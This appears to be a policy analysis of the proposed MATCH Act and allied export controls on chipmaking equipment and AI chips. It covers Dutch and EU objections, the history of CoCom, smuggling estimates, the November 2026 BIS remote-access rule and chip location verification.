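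Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December. Supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that law by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip export measures in the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Legislators planned a final vote before the year-end recess, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

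### What companies could lose

ASML has the most to lose. China accounts for about 20 percent of its sales this year, and 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion in servicing revenue at risk, but puts the total Chinese sales at risk as high as $9 billion.

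These figures measure different things, and the $9 billion is best read as an upper limit. The bill exempts allied-controlled plants in China, and ASML could sell some of the machines it would have sent to China to other customers. CNAS likewise calls the losses "real but manageable", given the demand for new chip plants elsewhere. But ASML cannot replace the income from servicing its machines in Chinese plants, which are thought to run more than 300 of its deep ultraviolet models.

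Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would come under the same pressure. Park writes that when Japan agreed to restrict equipment exports in 2023, some policymakers and business leaders feared retaliation from Beijing and harm to firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers. Germany has a stake through Zeiss, which makes the precision optics for lithography machines and would presumably sell fewer optics if ASML sold fewer machines.

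South Korea's position is more mixed. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory chip plants in China, and the exemption for allied-controlled plants should let them keep buying tools. They might even gain, since CXMT and YMTC are Chinese competitors in memory chips. But Congress could later remove the exemption, and China could retaliate against South Korean plants as easily as against Dutch suppliers.

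American toolmakers would also lose Chinese customers, because the bill adds restrictions on Hua Hong and CXMT. But they already must follow American rules that do not fully bind their foreign competitors. Ending this disadvantage is presumably part of the bill's appeal in Washington, and allies can see that.

### The Dutch and EU objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that it went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). This request has some chance of success because the waiver would let the administration legally delay enforcement. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as an initiative of Congress alone.

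The more immediate Dutch aim is to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes Sjoerdsma as saying that the link had made adoption much more likely. The campaign became more public over the following week:

- On 27 November ten Dutch MPs submitted a motion asking the government to press the Commission to reject the extraterritorial provisions publicly.
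- On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, another Global Times article. President Macron of France, standing beside him, called for European solidarity against economic pressure.
- The same day, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported a letter warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect.
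- On 4 December Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has sided with the Dutch and says allies should settle export controls by consultation. He and the Dutch ministers disagree with Washington about who decides and how much further the controls should go, but they do not oppose controls on China as such. The Netherlands has tightened its own equipment controls several times.

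ASML also argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose by speeding up China's development of its own equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Digitimes report. In response, Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China was bound to use the machines to develop a domestic industry that would eventually drive ASML and its competitors from the market, IO+ reports. CNAS adds that Chinese engineers already learn from the tools they import and from the people who service them.

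Both sides therefore expect China to try to replace ASML. If Moolenaar is right that China will succeed anyway, the bill costs ASML only the sales it would have made in the meantime. Those sales could still be worth many billions of dollars, and ASML has good reason to want them if it may lose the market either way. Moolenaar's reply is more persuasive as advice to the Dutch government, which has to consider security and the long run, than to ASML's shareholders.

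### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

Allied companies also have to consider China's response. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued its Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States. They let Chinese authorities forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign measures that the authorities consider unjustified. ASML could then face an American order to stop servicing a machine and a Chinese order to continue. IO+ also reports heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, and expects China to respond to the bill with further limits on raw materials.

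Chen and Tozzi think a common regime would solve this problem. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls, the United States would not need to apply the foreign direct product rule, and China would lose its legal basis for acting against ASML. This is a good argument for Dutch controls over American ones, but it only partly addresses the threat of retaliation. Beijing can restrict raw materials without the April regulations, and it might punish a voluntary Dutch decision more severely than one made under American pressure.

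### Would threats work?

James Lewis thinks allies would not join. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he writes that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Europeans suspect Washington of accommodating it. American leaders have spent a year criticising NATO and now need its members' help with China. Lewis thinks Europe should be easy to win over, because the EU already regards Chinese export policies as predatory, but he expects threats to waste that advantage. He also contrasts the 150-day deadline with the almost three years it took to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement.

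The record only partly supports him. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 it criticised American restrictions and then introduced its own. Stan describes the current Dutch resistance as a sharp turn, since the Dutch have mostly given way to the United States in the past.

The Wassenaar negotiators also had a harder task, since they had to satisfy many more governments and agree on conventional weapons too. After the American rules of October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan took about 150 days to announce equipment controls, which took effect four to six months later. An ally could therefore probably announce new controls before the MATCH Act's deadline but might not have them in force by then. Much would depend on what the commerce secretary accepted as "sufficient progress".

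Lewis's argument is stronger for a lasting regime. The earlier Dutch concessions followed negotiations between governments, and ministers could present them as national decisions. A public deadline in an American statute makes concessions much harder to present that way, particularly after the prime minister has called the bill unwise. CNAS replies that the alliance has already survived major shocks and that one more is unlikely to end it. That may be true, but a regime needs its members to share intelligence, inspect exports and update controls for years, and a government that joined to avoid a penalty could do all of this slowly.

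### Compensation and American chip sales

Park argues that the United States must acknowledge the uneven costs of its controls and offset them if it wants cooperation to last. The case for this is fairly strong, because all the allies would share the security benefits while a few companies in the Netherlands and Japan would bear a large part of the cost.

It is harder to say what an adequate offset would be. The largest relevant sum on offer is the $250 million that the State Department said in March it intended to allocate to the Pax Silica Fund. That is at most a quarter of the servicing revenue ASML could lose, and it is meant for minerals, manufacturing and supply-chain infrastructure, not compensation. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it the government had committed or spent. Congress would also find it awkward to pay ASML, Europe's most valuable listed company, for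 machines it did not sell to China. Orders from new chip plants in allied countries, or relief from American rules, would be easier to defend, but neither would help much with Chinese retaliation, which could fall on industries unrelated to chips.

The United States could win allies' trust more cheaply by accepting similar losses. IO+ reported in October 2026 that Dutch critics were pointing out that Washington had let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. President Trump had announced those terms in December 2025 for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Park had already warned that disagreement within the administration over Nvidia's sales made American efforts less credible.

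An American official could answer that the two policies are consistent, because selling China finished chips while withholding the tools to make them keeps China dependent. Even if that is good strategy, it makes the complaint about fairness worse, because allied companies would lose their Chinese revenue while Nvidia and the US Treasury shared the income from Nvidia's sales there. Even CNAS, which wants the MATCH Act to pass, calls this "a hard ask" and says the United States should tighten its own chip controls too. The measures that Scott endorsed on 3 December would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If Congress passed them together with the MATCH Act, the Dutch would lose one of their better arguments, but they could still object to American jurisdiction.

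## Could a new regime stop smuggling and keep computing power from China?

A standard argument for acting with allies is that when one country stops selling something, foreign competitors take over its customers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) gives the example of satellites. American restrictions encouraged foreign firms to design satellites without American parts, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

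This argument is strong for chipmaking equipment but fairly weak for AI chips. No Dutch or Japanese company sells a rival to Nvidia's best processors, so the United States can stop most legal sales of these chips by itself. It needs other governments mainly because the chips pass through their ports or sit in their data centres.

### The 2023 equipment deal

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding on chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but never published it, so outsiders have to infer its terms from the national rules that followed. Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the first Dutch rules followed two months later. The Dutch controls on some older immersion machines did not take effect until almost two years after the American rules. BIS had tried to close that gap alone in October 2023 by claiming authority over advanced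 lithography equipment with any American content.

Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chips and chemicals, as well as the lithography machines that Chen and Tozzi describe. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used deep ultraviolet machines to produce Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip in the "7-nanometre" class, and later made 5-nanometre chips. Lower numbers mean denser circuits, and the most advanced factories were then making 3-nanometre chips. SMIC's production was expensive because it got fewer usable chips from each batch than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

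Lind and Mastanduno also mention Huawei's Mate 60 phone, whose 7-nanometre chip, made by SMIC, caused alarm in Washington. The phone is weak evidence that the allies' delay mattered. It went on sale in August 2023, before the Dutch rules took effect, and SMIC may well have made the chip with machines it had owned for years. The delay probably had more effect on how many advanced chips SMIC could make afterwards.

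A regime could have helped by setting one start date for all members, as CoCom's decisions did. But months of talks among several governments would also warn Chinese buyers, unless members kept the talks secret or delayed large orders in the meantime. The 2023 deal also left differences over servicing and chemicals. The second Trump administration later had to negotiate with both allies about maintenance staff, and Japan resisted restrictions on its chemical exports.

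### What CoCom achieved

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom's history should make people pessimistic about controls on China, for three reasons.

**Controls tend to expand.** CoCom members wanted to restrict only goods of real military value. But in the late 1970s the US Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, and in the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The paper describes the same tendency now. BIS extended licensing to 43 more countries in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Allies have less reason to enforce a long list carefully.

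**Restricted goods get through.** By the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 agents collecting foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands. Some companies also helped willingly, including Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which sold the advanced milling equipment that let the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba agreed only after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade.

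**Enforcement divides allies.** After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that applied to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil the contracts.

CoCom was of some use, though. Lind and Mastanduno cite a study by Philip Hanson which found that it "probably" constrained Soviet military development in an important way. The official who ran the Defense Department's programme said controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology mattered more.

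Conditions for export controls are worse today in most ways than they were under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies are also much better at learning from foreign technology than Soviet ones were.

The comparison with CoCom is less discouraging for AI chips, because quantity matters so much. A few milling machines could improve a whole fleet of submarines, but the largest AI data centres use hundreds of thousands of chips. Smuggling on a scale that would have defeated CoCom's purpose could therefore still leave China well short of computing power.

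Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom. They argue that the broad mandate Wolf and Weinstein propose would undermine consensus, and that formal membership would force countries such as South Korea to choose between Washington and Beijing. A narrow mandate would address the first objection but not the second. They also count the lack of an institution among the weaknesses of the current controls, and their advice would leave that weakness in place.

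### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates each source of China's computing power separately in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. A newer estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects China's total at the end of 2026, assuming the trend before BIS's November rule continues, as reported by 정 (2026) in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

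| Source | ChinaTalk estimate, with 90% range | Institute for Progress share, end of 2026 | What a regime could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 24% | Common checks on data centre customers |
| Domestic production | 0.90 million (0.56–1.1 million) | Part of the remaining 54% | Restrict equipment, memory and servicing |
| Licensed and other legal imports | 0.46 million (0.40–0.57 million) | Part of the remaining 54% | Little, since Washington controls most sales |
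| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million (0.19–1.35 million) | 22% | Share customs data and inspect buyers |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 4.6 million | |

The figures for domestic chips rely on advertised performance, which real systems may not reach. The unit also undervalues Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, which runs models better than its raw speed suggests.

Delays over long-distance connections seem less likely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. Chips that train a model together need fast connections to one another, but the engineers directing them can be far away. 정 also reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas computing power.

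Licensed imports could grow, but had not by November 2026. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that American conditions had complicated H200 shipments and that Beijing was hesitant to buy.

Chen and Tozzi's "CoCom 2.0" has the right members for limiting Chinese chipmaking, but the table suggests a gap in its membership. It includes no country from Southeast Asia, where much of the rented computing power and many of the known diversion routes are.

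### Estimates of smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS extrapolated from reported cases by simulating many possible combinations of order sizes and numbers of smugglers. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

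ChinaTalk extended this method to 2025 and got a median cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. A single prosecution can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computing, combined an estimate based on chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains with one based on sales inside China. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumes is between 10 and 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and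 corporate fraud.

Chinese customs records show 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them, so the gap shows that servers pass through other countries but doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The trade category includes ordinary servers, but servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. *No Red Flags* says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would mean roughly a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a more cautious finding from September 2026, that trade data are consistent with over $3 billion of chips smuggled through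 Malaysia.

These studies are less independent than they may appear, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both borrowed assumptions from CNAS. But the trade data and the prosecutions also suggest extensive smuggling, which seems very likely to have supplied hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to address both diversion and remote access, and it took effect three days later. The rule does some of what a new regime would do, but through American regulation rather than an agreement between countries.

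The remote access part requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across linked ones. That is about 750 H100s. The rule still applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, or if a foreign manufacturer builds American chips into its own product. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

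BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters can still receive the chips without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their export control status.

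The early effects look substantial. 정 cites reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Damac, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already begun to limit its partners' rentals to Chinese customers. It also reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. High prices suggest the chips are scarce in China, but they also make smuggling more profitable.

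For chips that only American firms design, this rule probably reaches further than any agreement the allies could negotiate soon. But it is hard to enforce, because suppliers must find out who ultimately controls a data centre's customers, and American inspectors need local cooperation to check the information. The affected countries had no part in writing the rule, so they have little reason to help beyond fear of penalties.

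American policy may also change with relations between Washington and Beijing. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule after a dispute about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. A regime might not prevent such delays, but other members could object to them.

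### What shared enforcement would add

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced how restricted chips probably reach China, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records, and concluded that buyers exploit gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. Members of a regime could narrow these gaps by sharing customs data on individual shipments. Taiwan records which servers leave for Malaysia, and Malaysia records which servers leave again, but neither record alone shows where a particular machine went.

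They could also inspect data centres together. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch cites, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, but inspectors would have noticed it earlier if they had counted the processors soon after delivery. American agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, about a year after the Commerce Department opened its investigation. Countries can therefore cooperate without a regime, though perhaps not quickly or routinely.

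More enforcement staff would help whether or not allies join. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, then 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. CNAS estimated that smugglers had earned about $140 million in three reported cases, compared with a BIS enforcement budget of $55 million a year. A regime could divide the work among its members' inspectors, although some members would need new budgets too.

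CNAS also recommends chip location verification, which would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is still in the region.

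The method has several limits:

- A slow reply may mean only that the network is slow.
- A chip that its owner keeps offline sends no reply at all.
- An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another machine.
- A chip's location does not show who is using it, so the method cannot detect remote access.

Measuring what chips do would address the last problem, but the technology is much less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Ansari thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since they cannot expect to stop a determined government from tampering with it. Inspectors would then need access to the chips, which a regime could arrange more easily than BIS could alone.

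The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips and make exporters report suspected diversion. According to ABC News, a similar chip-tracking measure was still among the Senate's proposals in mid-November 2026. If such a measure became law, the United States could require location verification for Nvidia's exports without allied consent, but it would still depend on other countries to look for chips that stopped responding.

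### Would controls slow China down?

James Lewis does not regard chips as a decisive chokepoint. If he is right, even a well-enforced regime would be less valuable. Other sceptics fear that controls strengthen Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Lind and Mastanduno add that Chinese developers have responded to scarcity by learning to write more efficient software and to combine many weaker chips, and they point to the strong model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

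Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives the sceptics some support. According to its data, China now gets more AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, going by the chips' advertised performance. This happened after official Nvidia exports paused.

But Huawei overtook a supplier that could barely sell in China, and Huawei's total output is still small. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

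A better sceptical argument is that Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones despite this gap, so computing power may matter less than supporters of controls believe. But Chinese developers have not relied on Chinese chips alone. If the Institute for Progress is right, they get 46 percent of their computing power from smuggled chips and overseas rentals. CNAS found in 2025 that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. The strength of Chinese models is therefore at least partly evidence of poor enforcement, and nobody has yet seen how their developers would do under effective controls.

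The effect may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Even so, it thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. If China smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Huawei's output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so Korean controls on it would probably be among the most useful a new regime could obtain.
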